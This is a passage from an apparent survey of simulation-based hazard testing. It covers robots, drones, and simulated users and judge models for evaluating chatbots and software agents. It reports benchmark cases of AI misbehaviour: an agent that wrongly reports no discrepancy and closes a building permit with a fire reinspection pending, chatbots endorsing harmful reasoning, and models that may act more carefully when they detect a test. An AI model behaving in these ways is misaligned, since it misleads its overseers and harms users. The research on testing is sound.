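With 500 runs, taking the highest risk first was clearly better than random search. The worst of its ten tests found 30 hazardous behaviours, and the best random test found 29. With 300 runs, it was no better than random search. Picking by chance did worse than random search with both 300 and 500 runs, which Huck and colleagues attribute to time wasted on low-risk sequences.

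The advantage probably disappeared because of how the search divides its runs. With 500 runs, it can try all 266 sequences once and leave 234 runs for the optimiser, enough for about 29 sequences. With 300 runs, exploration stops after 180 sequences, so the 86 furthest from the normal routine are never tried. The optimiser then has only 120 runs, enough for about 15 sequences.

Three hundred random draws would also cover about 180 different sequences, but they would come from the whole list, which matters because many of the hazards were far from the normal routine. With 300 runs, random search found hazards with an average error distance of 3.0, compared with 2.6 for the guided search. The guided search found about as many hazards, but they involved fewer mistakes by the worker on average, so an engineer who can fix only a few problems might still prefer its results.

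Many of the 34 hazardous behaviours found may be variants of the same few collisions. Huck and colleagues had deliberately built in flaws that let both the robot and the cart hit the worker, and their method does not reward finding a new kind of accident over another example of a familiar one. The simulated worker also cannot stray from the normal walking path, so the search cannot find hazards that arise from straying.

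### Keeping the worst failure in each cell

Quality diversity search rewards variety. Analysts choose a few features of a scenario, such as how imprecisely the user steers, and divide the range of each into intervals to form a grid. The search then tries to fill as many cells as possible. In each cell it keeps only the run with the highest "quality", meaning the one in which the system performed worst.

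In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's main experiments, a simulated user steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles on a table. The robot is not told which bottle the user wants, so it estimates a probability for each, updates the probabilities as the user moves the joystick, and adds its own movement towards the more likely bottle. Engineers designed this method, called hindsight optimization, by hand instead of training it on data.

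Nine numbers define a scenario. Four give the positions of the bottles. The user heads for the chosen bottle through five intermediate points, and the other five numbers set how far each point is shifted sideways, up to 5 centimetres. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the chosen bottle, and a run stops after 10 seconds.

The grid has 25 intervals for the distance between the bottles and 100 for the user's deviation from a straight path, which makes 2,500 cells. If the five sideways shifts are d₁ to d₅, the deviation is:

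deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

To fill the grid, Fontaine and Nikolaidis use an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

1. The search simulates 100 random scenarios.
2. It measures the features of each scenario to find the cell where it belongs.
3. It stores the scenario if the cell is empty or if the new run took longer than the stored one.
4. It picks a stored scenario at random, changes its nine numbers slightly, simulates the result and returns to step 2.

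Suppose a scenario with a precise user and widely spaced bottles takes six seconds. It replaces a five-second scenario in the same cell, even if the search has already found ten-second failures with careless users. A search for the single worst case would discard the six-second scenario.

The search also uses stored scenarios to create new ones, because a small change to one often produces a scenario that belongs in a neighbouring cell. Choosing which stored scenarios to change at random is hard to improve on. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) instead favoured stored solutions whose offspring seemed most likely to remain in the collection. In tests on a simulated arm and two walking tasks, a moderate preference did no better than random choice, and a strong one did worse.

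### Robot-arm experiments

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that searches for the single worst case. Each method simulated 10,000 scenarios per trial, with five trials per setting. One setting used "rationality", an estimate of how directly the user steers towards the goal, in the grid instead of the user's deviation. Another added a third bottle.

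The table gives the share of cells filled, followed by the QD-score, the sum of the scores in all filled cells. With 2,500 cells and a limit of 10 seconds, the maximum QD-score is 25,000.

| Method | Distance and deviation | Distance and rationality | Distance and deviation, three bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 48.4%; 7,782 | 22.3%; 3,464 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 38.9%; 7,422 | 24.8%; 4,540 | 34.5%; 7,265 |
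| MAP-Elites | 63.0%; 11,216 | 62.8%; 10,128 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

A filled cell may not contain a failure, because the arm may have reached the bottle quickly even in the worst run found there. In the first setting, the average time per filled cell (the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells) is about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random search. CMA-ES therefore found slower runs on average, but in far fewer cells.

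Random search fills few cells because random scenarios are less varied than they seem. The deviation combines five random shifts. Each has a 10% chance of being under half a centimetre, so all five are that small in only one scenario in 100,000. A random search of 10,000 scenarios would probably not include such a precise user.

MAP-Elites did reach those cells, and some contained a surprising failure. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly towards the far bottle, the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there.

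Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The robot's cost function, which determines its movements, gives a much lower cost to an object once the arm is close to it, so when the arm passed the near bottle, the robot assigned a very high probability to that bottle being the goal. The simulated user also pushes the joystick less as the arm approaches the next intermediate point, and the robot's own movement cancelled out this weak command. Removing the part of the cost function that lowers the cost near an object solved the problem.

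The failure depends partly on the human model. When the simulated user pushed as hard as possible, the arm moved on, so a real user could always reach the right bottle eventually, but only by working against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with real joystick inputs, which shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator but not how often they would.

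Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the same search to compare two designs, hindsight optimization and policy blending. Policy blending mixes the user's command with the robot's, in this case 40% and 60%. They placed an obstacle in front of a single goal and added collision as a third feature, so the grid had separate cells for runs with and without a collision. After 20,000 scenarios for each design, the search had filled 69% of the grid for policy blending and 47% for hindsight optimization.

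The higher figure is a bad sign here, because many of the additional cells contain collisions. In some of these collisions, an almost perfect user was steering safely round one side of the obstacle and the robot round the other, and the average of the two led straight into it. Hindsight optimization had very few collisions, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute those to occasional delays in the simulator.

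The analyst still has to choose the features. The grid covered the distance between the bottles but not whether one stood behind the other, which turned out to matter. The search found the problem anyway because the bottles' positions were among the nine numbers it could vary. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding alignment as a feature and searching again.

### Surrogate models for slow simulations

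Running ten thousand simulations is practical when each covers a few seconds of joystick control. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) studies a longer task, in which a person labels three boxes while a robot arm stamps them. The person and robot cannot work on the same box at once, so the robot estimates which box the person is heading for and chooses another. Simulating one scenario takes a couple of minutes.

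To run fewer simulations, the team trains a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict their results. It first predicts where the person and the robot will spend their time, then uses this to predict the completion time and the features that define the grid.

The search alternates between the surrogate and the simulator. It first runs a quality diversity search on the surrogate's predictions, which take little compute, and selects promising scenarios from the resulting grid. A separate program moves any boxes that overlap or lie outside the work area, and the simulator runs the corrected scenarios. The results are added to the final grid and to the surrogate's training data, so the surrogate's predictions improve as the search continues.

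The table compares QD-scores after 10,000 simulations. CMA-MAE is a newer quality diversity algorithm that learns which changes to a scenario are likely to improve the grid. The last column gives results for CMA-MAE with a surrogate. Scores can't be compared across rows because the grids and time limits differ.

| Task and what the search varies | MAP-Elites | CMA-MAE | CMA-MAE with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
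| Joystick: bottle positions and user's path | 11,758 | 17,972 | 21,043 |
| Boxes: positions (grid of box spacing and wrong guesses) | 67,731 | 87,400 | 112,962 |
| Boxes: positions (grid of robot path length and waiting time) | 18,435 | 15,612 | 18,734 |
| Boxes: positions, plus person's speed and rationality (grid of box spacing and wrong guesses) | 81,006 | 120,687 | 120,790 |

The surrogate improved on CMA-MAE by 17% to 29% in the first three rows. In the third row, it was not significantly better than the much simpler MAP-Elites, which could easily produce different path lengths by moving the boxes slightly.

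The last row, where the search could also change the person's speed and rationality, matters most for studying human behaviour. Here the surrogate gave almost no advantage. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that these changes affect the person's path much more than moving a box does, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The search also found much the same kinds of failure as before, probably because the team had limited how slow or irrational the person could be.

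A surrogate also takes time to train and run. It saved time overall in the box task, but in the joystick task, where each simulation lasted only seconds, the search with a surrogate took longer to reach the same results as the methods without one. A surrogate's predictions can help even when they are inaccurate. Only 2% to 4% of scenarios landed in the exact cell it predicted, but they landed close enough to that cell for the search to spread across the grid.

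Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios on a real robot, with a person copying the simulated movements. In one, the robot estimated that the person was probably not heading for the second box, so it set off towards that box. The person was going there too, and the robot had to travel all the way back to another box. This shows that the failure happens if someone acts in that way. The team did not test how people behave when free to choose, because such failures are so rare that a study would need very many participants.

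Some of the failures were false alarms. For example, small errors in the file describing the robot prevented the simulated arm from reaching certain positions that the real arm could reach. The search favored these positions because they produced long delays. The team then corrected the errors.

### Learned robots and the choice of features

The robots in these experiments follow rules that engineers designed. More recent work applies quality diversity to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 properties of a scene, including object positions, lighting and camera angle, while keeping the instruction the same.

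The Q-DEG method takes its features from the network's internal activity at the start of each run, so an analyst does not have to name them. This activity serves as a measure of how the network initially represents the scene. Two scenes belong in different cells if the network responds to them differently. Q-DEG reduces thousands of activity values to two numbers, which keep about half of the variation.

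The three models tested succeed at least 96% of the time on the standard tasks, but Q-DEG, random variation and CMA-ES each found hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed. The CMA-ES scenes tended to cluster around a few arrangements, while those from Q-DEG looked more varied. With the most robust of the three models, Q-DEG also found more failures than CMA-ES.

Zhao and colleagues then trained each model on its own successful runs in the scenes they had found. Average success across the standard tasks and three sets of difficult scenes rose by 4 to 18 percentage points, a larger gain than training on scenes from either of the other methods produced. Success on the standard tasks alone fell slightly.

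Analysts would have to change Q-DEG before using it to look for hazards. It tries each scene four times and scores the scene zero if the robot fails every time, because the training needs at least one success to copy. A hazard analyst would want to keep those scenes. The search also does not vary human behaviour. Zhao and colleagues describe a related method, Q-DIG, that comes closer by searching for instructions that describe the task accurately but still make the robot fail.

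It is an open question whether varied scenes lead to varied failures. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by comparing images, but a system can fail for the same reason in two scenes that look very different. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a system for generating industrial robot tasks and makes a similar point. Its layouts can differ without requiring different abilities from the robot, and it is hard to identify which variations change what the robot has to do.

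### Unexpected inputs to drones

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the actions of people who operate small drones for emergency response. In 2023, one of the team's drones crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary and had left the throttle slightly too high. Chambers and colleagues think blaming the pilot is short-sighted, and look instead for design weaknesses that make ordinary mistakes dangerous.

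A HIFuzz test specifies an action and when to take it, such as switching flight mode while the drone is taking off. The pilot can change mode, move the throttle or stop the motors. Combining these actions with different flight modes, stages of flight, throttle positions, winds and geofence settings gives about 160,524 possible tests, not counting differences in exact timing.

The tests move from simulation to the field in three stages:

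| Who acts as the pilot | Where the drone flies | Tests run |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Simulation | 700 |
| A person with a real hand-held controller | Simulation | 29 |
| A person with a real hand-held controller | Outdoors | 1 |

The 700 automated tests covered less than 0.5% of the possible combinations. A program marked a flight as abnormal if the drone flew too high or for too long, landed too fast or did not complete its mission. The team then sorted the results into nine clusters and used the clusters to choose typical failures and unusual cases for people to repeat. HIFuzz looks for variety after running the tests, whereas quality diversity uses variety to choose the next test.

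Two researchers repeated the 29 selected tests, with a phone app signaling when to act. Four reviewers initially disagreed about 12 of the outcomes, but eventually judged 19 of the 29 problematic and 10 acceptable. Three tests of the kill switch, which should stop the motors, had different outcomes. In one, the drone landed immediately, as intended. In another, it flew back to its launch point. In the third, the autonomous pilot kept counteracting the command, and the drone crashed.

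The team sorted the problems into eight types. Some came from expecting too much of the pilot at busy moments. For example, the flight controller required the throttle to be fully down before takeoff, but a pilot who later took control needed it in neutral, or the drone would drop. Pilots therefore had to move it to neutral during takeoff, often while supervising several drones, and in the field they frequently left it slightly out of position. The team changed the software so that the drone can take off with the throttle in neutral.

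Other problems arose when the pilot switched to an unsuitable mode or did not notice that the drone had changed mode by itself. In one simulated flight, the pilot switched to a mode with less automatic control while the drone was climbing, and the drone kept climbing until it reached 377 metres.

Two of the eight types were completely unexpected. One was the struggle between the pilot and the autonomous software, which did not detect that a person was trying to take over. Chambers and colleagues compare this to the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, in which automation repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The other involved a switch on the controller that let the pilot select a mode in which the drone no longer responded to the controller.

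The single outdoor test confirmed that one of the fixes worked. Outdoor testing matters because some faults never appear in simulation. The team's drones once had a fault that affected about one in seven real takeoffs but never occurred in the simulator.

The tests used a simple flight between waypoints, so they mainly examined conventional automation, although the same drones use AI vision to search for people. The researchers also made each mistake deliberately, as instructed, so the results show what can happen after a mistake but not how often pilots would make it or whether they would recover. The team tested only its own system and did not compare HIFuzz with another way of choosing tests.

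### Choosing a method

The risk-guided search is best for finding which small departures from a fixed routine are dangerous. It needs a list of actions, rules about their order and enough simulation runs to try most of the possible sequences. If engineers can also write a simple model of the machines, the two-layer method usually finds more hazards with the same number of runs, although Huck concludes that each method has its uses.

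Quality diversity is useful for finding limits when analysts know which features matter but not which values are dangerous. For UCA-1, the grid's axes could be the crew's delay and the other aircraft's rate of descent. Within each cell, the search could vary other conditions, such as how hard the crew pushes the nose down, and keep the closest encounter. The near mid-air collisions would form a diagonal band, because the dangerous delays get shorter as the other aircraft descends faster. A surrogate is worth adding if each simulation takes minutes.

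HIFuzz is the best suited of the three to testing what operators can do with the real controls and whether they understand how the machine responds. It also works when no single number can measure what went wrong, because people review the results. It can test only a few cases with people, but a quality diversity search could help choose those cases by supplying failures from different parts of the search's grid.

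None of these methods estimates how likely a failure is. To decide which failure to fix first, a designer needs data on how often people behave in the way that causes each one, or a probability model like the one adaptive stress testing uses.

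## Simulated users for conversational AI and software agents

The simulated people in the methods described so far move a joystick, walk to a storage station or flip a switch on a drone's controller, so a few numbers or a short list of actions can describe what they do. This no longer works when an AI system advises someone in words or carries out tasks for them in software, because both the person and the AI system can reply with any sentence. Researchers therefore use a language model to play the person, and usually a second one to judge whether the conversation went wrong.

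### What changes in the control loop

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a program that edits a database. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that helps a city office process building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed all its inspections, but in the original records a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. The simulated user mentions a deadline and keeps asking the agent to move the permit along. The agent checks the records, writes that it found no discrepancy, and closes the permit.

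The unsafe control action is closing the permit while the reinspection is pending. The same command would be safe a week later if the building had passed by then. A computer can detect this failure because the agent called a tool the scenario had ruled out.

Advice is harder to check, because the harm happens in the user's life and may build up over many turns. In one test from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user was weighing a job offer in another city. The chatbot first helped the user compare the options. When the user grew frustrated, it told them to decline, and when challenged, it went back to discussing the trade-offs. The severity of this failure can't be measured as a distance, and a judge who read only the last reply would miss that the chatbot had told the user to decline.

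### The usual pipeline

Most systems of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Analysts write a scenario family, which describes a type of failure, the limit the AI system must respect and the pressure a user might apply.
2. People or a language model turn the family into many specific scenarios.
3. A language model receives a persona and a goal, and plays the user.
4. The system under test replies, using simulated tools if it has any, until the conversation ends or reaches a turn limit.
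5. A judge model reads the transcript and decides whether it meets the failure condition.
6. The analysts vary the persona, the pressure or the system's instructions, and run it again.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this loop, *HAICOSYSTEM*. They wrote 21 scenarios by hand and had GPT-4o adapt 111 more from earlier datasets, in fields such as healthcare and finance. GPT-4o also played the user, simulated the tools and judged the results. The agent did not know the user's goal, and the user could not see the agent's tools. Some users were malicious, while others meant well but gave vague instructions.

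The judge found safety risks in 62% of more than 8,000 simulated conversations with 12 models. The conversations revealed up to three times as many risks as a set of single prompts. Well-meaning users helped agents avoid risks by sharing information, so the results depend partly on how much the simulated users share.

### Generating scenarios for software agents

ForesightSafety-SAGE automates most of the scenario writing. It starts from 16 types of failure, such as drifting away from the original goal or trusting a misleading document. For each type, experts write seven complete scenarios and GPT-5.4 drafts 100 more. A filter then keeps 60 of the drafts, limiting how many have similar themes or patterns of tool use. Together with the experts' seven, this gives 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total. Two people reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their verdicts were favourable.

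Jia and colleagues ran every scenario twice with each of 12 agents, for up to four turns, once with instructions saying that the agent was trusted to work independently and once with a warning about the risks of its own actions. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. Two Claude models were unsafe in less than 10% of runs, and Llama-3.3-70B in more than 80%. All 12 models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but it helped least with failures caused by misleading information, outside inducements or long tasks.

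The team ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten to see whether harm builds up. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, a net increase of 11 runs. Six of the 11 came from one type of failure, in which small errors accumulate over many steps, so longer conversations matter much more for some hazards than for others.

### Choosing and steering the simulated user

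ImpactBench tests how chatbots affect their users' learning, relationships, health and other parts of life. It has 809 metrics, each for one behaviour, such as encouraging users to think a decision through. Each metric has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. With ten chatbots, that makes 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

To choose a model to play the user, five experts rated the realism of six candidates over ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, at 0.42 standard deviations above the average rating, and the runner-up was 0.04 above. The experts did not compare the candidates with records of real users, so the scores measure only how realistic each model seemed to them. In a later check, ten experts rated 81% of 86 conversations as somewhat or very realistic.

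The simulated user improvises most of the conversation, but at certain turns it must make a planned move, such as pushing back or mentioning a deadline. This exposes every chatbot to similar pressure. Two runs of the same scenario differed on 6.1% of the planned objectives, compared with 18.9% when the simulator had no such instructions. The failure rate rose from 35.9% to 39.8% when the simulator was told to try to provoke a failure, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the instruction may have had no effect.

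The chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided harmful behaviours, such as doing a student's work for them, in only 16.3% of tests. Experts judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they reviewed, so the test results are not estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

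### A simulated user with a psychological model

A persona describes what someone is like, but it may not determine how they will change during a conversation. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) adds a network of psychological causes. Its nodes are events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations, and its arrows show which ones trigger or reinforce others. For example, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse. The network lets the simulated user deteriorate over many turns. Some links start hidden and may emerge later in the conversation.

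Two models do the work. The Observer builds a network from a description of the person, and the Actor plays a person with that network. In training, the Actor holds several conversations with a simulated therapist. The Observer reads each conversation and reconstructs the network from it, and the conversation receives a score:

score = similarity(reconstructed network, original network)

Training then favours higher-scoring conversations, so the Actor learns to behave in a way that reveals the intended causes without copying anyone's exact words. But the same Observer both builds the original network and reconstructs it, so a high score shows that the two models are consistent with each other but doesn't show that real people work this way.

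The networks derive from 516 published psychotherapy cases, but the Actor was first trained in dialogue on 423 conversations between two language models. Its training data included no transcripts of real patients.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each interviewed SimAI and three earlier patient simulators. SimAI had the highest average authenticity score, 4.60 out of 5. It scored lower than the best earlier simulator on staying in role (3.87 compared with 4.47), perhaps because its behaviour is more varied.

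The team then simulated long conversations between 42 vulnerable users and three chatbots. GPT-4o had the highest risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The failures included agreeing too much with harmful reasoning and giving inappropriate advice. Li and colleagues say that these safety findings depend on how valid the simulator is.

### Do language models behave like the people they imitate?

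*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison between simulated users and people. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings or handles retail orders. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, then 31 simulators played the same role in the same tasks with the same agent.

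For each feature of behaviour, such as politeness, they compared its rate among simulated users (*M*) with its rate among people (*H*):

agreement = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so the agreement score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. An overall index combines averages of such scores with how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

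The simulators were also wordier than people, gave more specific details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Testing with the most favourable simulator would therefore underestimate the agent's failure rate with people by about 40%.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,000 real conversations with chatbots. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. General-purpose models given a persona wrote between 309 and 2,102, revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. In HAICOSYSTEM, well-meaning simulated users made agents safer by sharing information. If real users share less, the agents are probably less safe with them than the simulation suggests.

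Results can also depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator in *Lost in Simulation*, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated users also matched some groups of people less closely than others. The average gap between success rates with simulated and real users was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

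In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots and created a simulated twin of each person. As a group, the twins ranked the chatbots much as the people did, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, discussed different topics and reacted differently over several turns. A simulation may therefore identify the safer of two chatbots but still misrepresent how a particular person comes to harm.

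*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. Special training can also make a simulator sound human. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators tried to pick the real conversation from a pair in which the other was simulated. They succeeded more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the model had been trained for the role. Realistic messages do not show that the model reacts as people do in the rare, dangerous conversations that a hazard search is meant to find.

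Researchers disagree about what to conclude when an AI system performs worse with a specially trained simulator. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work in which such simulators exposed weaknesses that cooperative ones had hidden. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success with specialised simulators, even lower than with people, but they attribute it to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. One simulator sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A failure caused by such a mistake is a false alarm, so analysts need to read the simulated user's side of a failed conversation before blaming the AI system.

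Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) audited the simulated user in *PresenceBench* and found that it had broken the rules about task information and how to run the conversation. They therefore treated the outcomes that depended on it as diagnostic only.

Evidence that simulated users behave like real ones is weakest for vulnerable users, because deliberately exposing vulnerable people to a risky chatbot would be unethical. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with 30 personas and had annotators rate how distressed and how delusional each user seemed. The ratings agreed well with the intended distress (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderately with the intended delusion (0.57). Annotators could therefore recognise the traits the personas were meant to show, but nobody had compared the personas with real patients' conversations.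 *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives the same warning about its own simulated users.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

The judge model plays the part that the 500-foot and 100-foot limits play in aviation, but it makes mistakes. These are the checks against human reviewers:

| System | Judge compared with people | People compared with one another |
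|---|---|---|
| HAICOSYSTEM | 90% accurate on 100 conversations | Not compared here |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | 78.1% agreement on 160 runs | 80.0% agreement |
| ImpactBench | 83.3% agreement with the majority of experts | 44.4% to 73.3% agreement, depending on the metric |

ImpactBench also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

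If chance alone would give 50% agreement, κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.67, which matches the reported value. The low agreement between experts is the larger problem. If experts can't agree on whether a chatbot failed, a better judge model won't resolve the disagreement, and the failure condition needs rewriting.

A judge's verdict can be debatable. In one ForesightSafety-SAGE scenario, a user asks for a list of old files that might be worth deleting, then tells the agent to delete the largest batch without stopping to confirm each file. The agent does so, and the judge labels the run unsafe because the scenario requires explicit confirmation of the exact files. Some reviewers might reasonably object that the user had just given permission.

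Using several judge models helps less if they make the same mistakes. This may be the case in ForesightSafety-SAGE, where most pairs of judges agreed with each other on more than 85% of runs, a higher rate than between the main judge and people. The judge in ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten chatbots under test. It ranked second on both kinds of metric, behind another GPT-5.6 model. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues note that judge models tend to favour their own output, so an independent judge would make that ranking more convincing.

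When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber correct ones, as with the physicians who checked AI advice. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are unsafe and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it flags 990 safe conversations and only 90 unsafe ones. It also misses ten unsafe conversations, which reviewers won't find if they read only the flagged ones.

Fixed rules avoid some of these problems but have their own. In the τ-bench study, a program checked whether the database ended in the expected state. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures. For a hazard such as the closed building permit, a rule that detects the forbidden command is still useful because it gives the same result every time. But it can miss an agent that misleads its supervisor without calling any forbidden tool.

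### Models that notice the test

The system under test may recognise that it is in a simulation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine to what extent the chatbots in ImpactBench did so. They gave the simulated user instructions meant to make recognition less likely and checked transcripts for leaked instructions, but neither step shows that the chatbots were unaware of the simulation.

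People can also recognize simulated users by their writing. If annotators can identify a general-purpose model more than 98% of the time, a capable chatbot may be able to as well, though the annotators had a real conversation for comparison. Long, polite and unusually complete messages are possible clues.

Test awareness can distort the results in either direction. A chatbot that behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test produces missed alarms. One that treats the conversation as fiction may do something it would not do with a real user, which is a false alarm. Researchers could look for the effect by replaying a real conversation up to its last message and comparing the chatbot's reply with its reply to a simulated version of that conversation. If the replies differ, they would still have to determine whether the chatbot had detected the simulation or responded to different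 wording.

### Risk lists and hazard analysis

The four main systems all start from something other than a hazard analysis. ForesightSafety-SAGE starts from its 16 types of failure. ImpactBench uses experts' proposals, existing benchmarks and published lists of harms. HAICOSYSTEM combines fields of work with users' intentions and adds a checklist of safe and risky outcomes for each scenario. SimAI starts from psychotherapy cases and scores its safety tests with an existing framework for conversations about delusional beliefs.

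*Who Analyses the Analyser?* analyses a tool built around a language model. The tool's control structure includes the model, the software that checks its output, the gate that releases results and an on-call engineer. The analysis produces rules for preventing unsafe control actions, each of which applies at a specific point in the software.

A list of risk categories is quicker to use and makes it easy to compare many models. It covers the kinds of failure that someone has already named, and an equal number of scenarios in each category can make the coverage look more complete than it is. STPA's four ways for a command to be unsafe give analysts a way to look for gaps. For a chatbot that can advise a user to seek urgent help, they might be:

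| How the advice is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The user describes a crisis, and the chatbot carries on with the original topic |
| Given | The chatbot sends a user who is merely annoyed to the emergency services |
| Given too late | The chatbot suggests help only after agreeing with a dangerous belief for many turns |
| Stopped too soon | The chatbot suggests help once, then drops the subject when the user objects |

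ImpactBench's desirable behaviours can reveal the first kind, and its harmful behaviours can reveal the second. The other two depend on timing, which is easy to lose when a judge gives one yes-or-no verdict for a whole conversation. Scoring every turn, as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* does, would help. It would also provide something like a miss distance, which a search could use to concentrate on conversations that were getting worse. ImpactBench does not search this way and runs each scenario once per chatbot.

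A control structure would also show which people the simulation leaves out. In the permit scenario, the safe course is to ask a supervisor for confirmation, but the simulation has no supervisor, and a run counts as safe if the agent asks. A real supervisor with a long queue might approve the request without reading the records, and the building would still open without its fire inspection.

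## What the results prove and how they are put to use

When the simulated agent closed the building permit before the fire inspection, the run proved that this failure can happen in the simulation. It did not prove that an agent in a real permit office would do the same, or that fixing the problem would leave no others. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
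| The failure exists in the simulation | One run that other people can replay |
| The failure exists in reality | Evidence that the real system, people and surroundings behave as they did in the run |
| No other failures remain | A check of every possible run, in a model that includes every condition that matters |

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) requires a valid test to have reproducible results, so the team has to keep the software version, the starting state and the random numbers.

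To show that a failure is real, analysts must check each part of the simulation separately. The ACAS X stress tests ran the actual program, so only the aircraft, the pilots and the traffic were models. Engineers can check a model of aircraft motion with flight tests. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. But the aircraft had to stay safely apart, so no flight could reproduce a near mid-air collision.

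Models of people are harder to check. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular driving simulators, including CARLA, typically control the surrounding traffic with simple rules or replayed recordings. Such a simulator can reproduce a car's brakes accurately and still simulate other drivers who don't react as people do.

Analysts can almost never prove that they have found every failure in a realistic system, so they usually make the weaker claim that failures are rare under stated conditions. Guidance from the University of York on highly automated driving says that simulation is better at showing that a system copes with known triggering conditions than with unknown ones, and that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

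### Why a directed search gives no failure rate

The share of runs that fail depends on which runs analysts choose. In the earlier encounter where TCAS tells a crew to descend, the dangerous response times are above 17 seconds if the other aircraft stays level, and between 3 and 11 seconds if it descends at 1,000 feet per minute. The table compares response times spread evenly from 0 to 25 seconds with response times drawn from the distribution in Stroeve's 2023 simulations.

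| Other aircraft | Failures, evenly spread delays | Failures, Stroeve's delays |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 32% | 0.03% |
| Descends at 1,000 feet per minute | 32% | 99% |

One of the two encounters fails about 3,500 times as often as the other when delays are realistic, but they look equally dangerous when delays are evenly spread. A search for failures would quickly find them in both encounters and would not reveal this difference either.

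Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that a directed search leaves unknown. They call it the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, or *pfs*:

pfs = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if scenario *x* ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how often *x* occurs in real operation. A directed search finds scenarios for which I(x) is 1. To get a rate, analysts also need Op(x) and the results for all the other scenarios. Adaptive stress testing uses a probability model, but it looks for the most likely failure instead of adding up the probabilities of all failures. The 18 failures it found from 100 ACAS X starting situations are therefore not a failure rate.

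The number of failures found is also a poor guide to how much safer the fixes will make a system. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a thousand of those prevents as many failures as fixing one five-year bug. Random testing tends to find the frequent bugs without guidance on where to look. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither random nor targeted testing is always better, even at improving safety.

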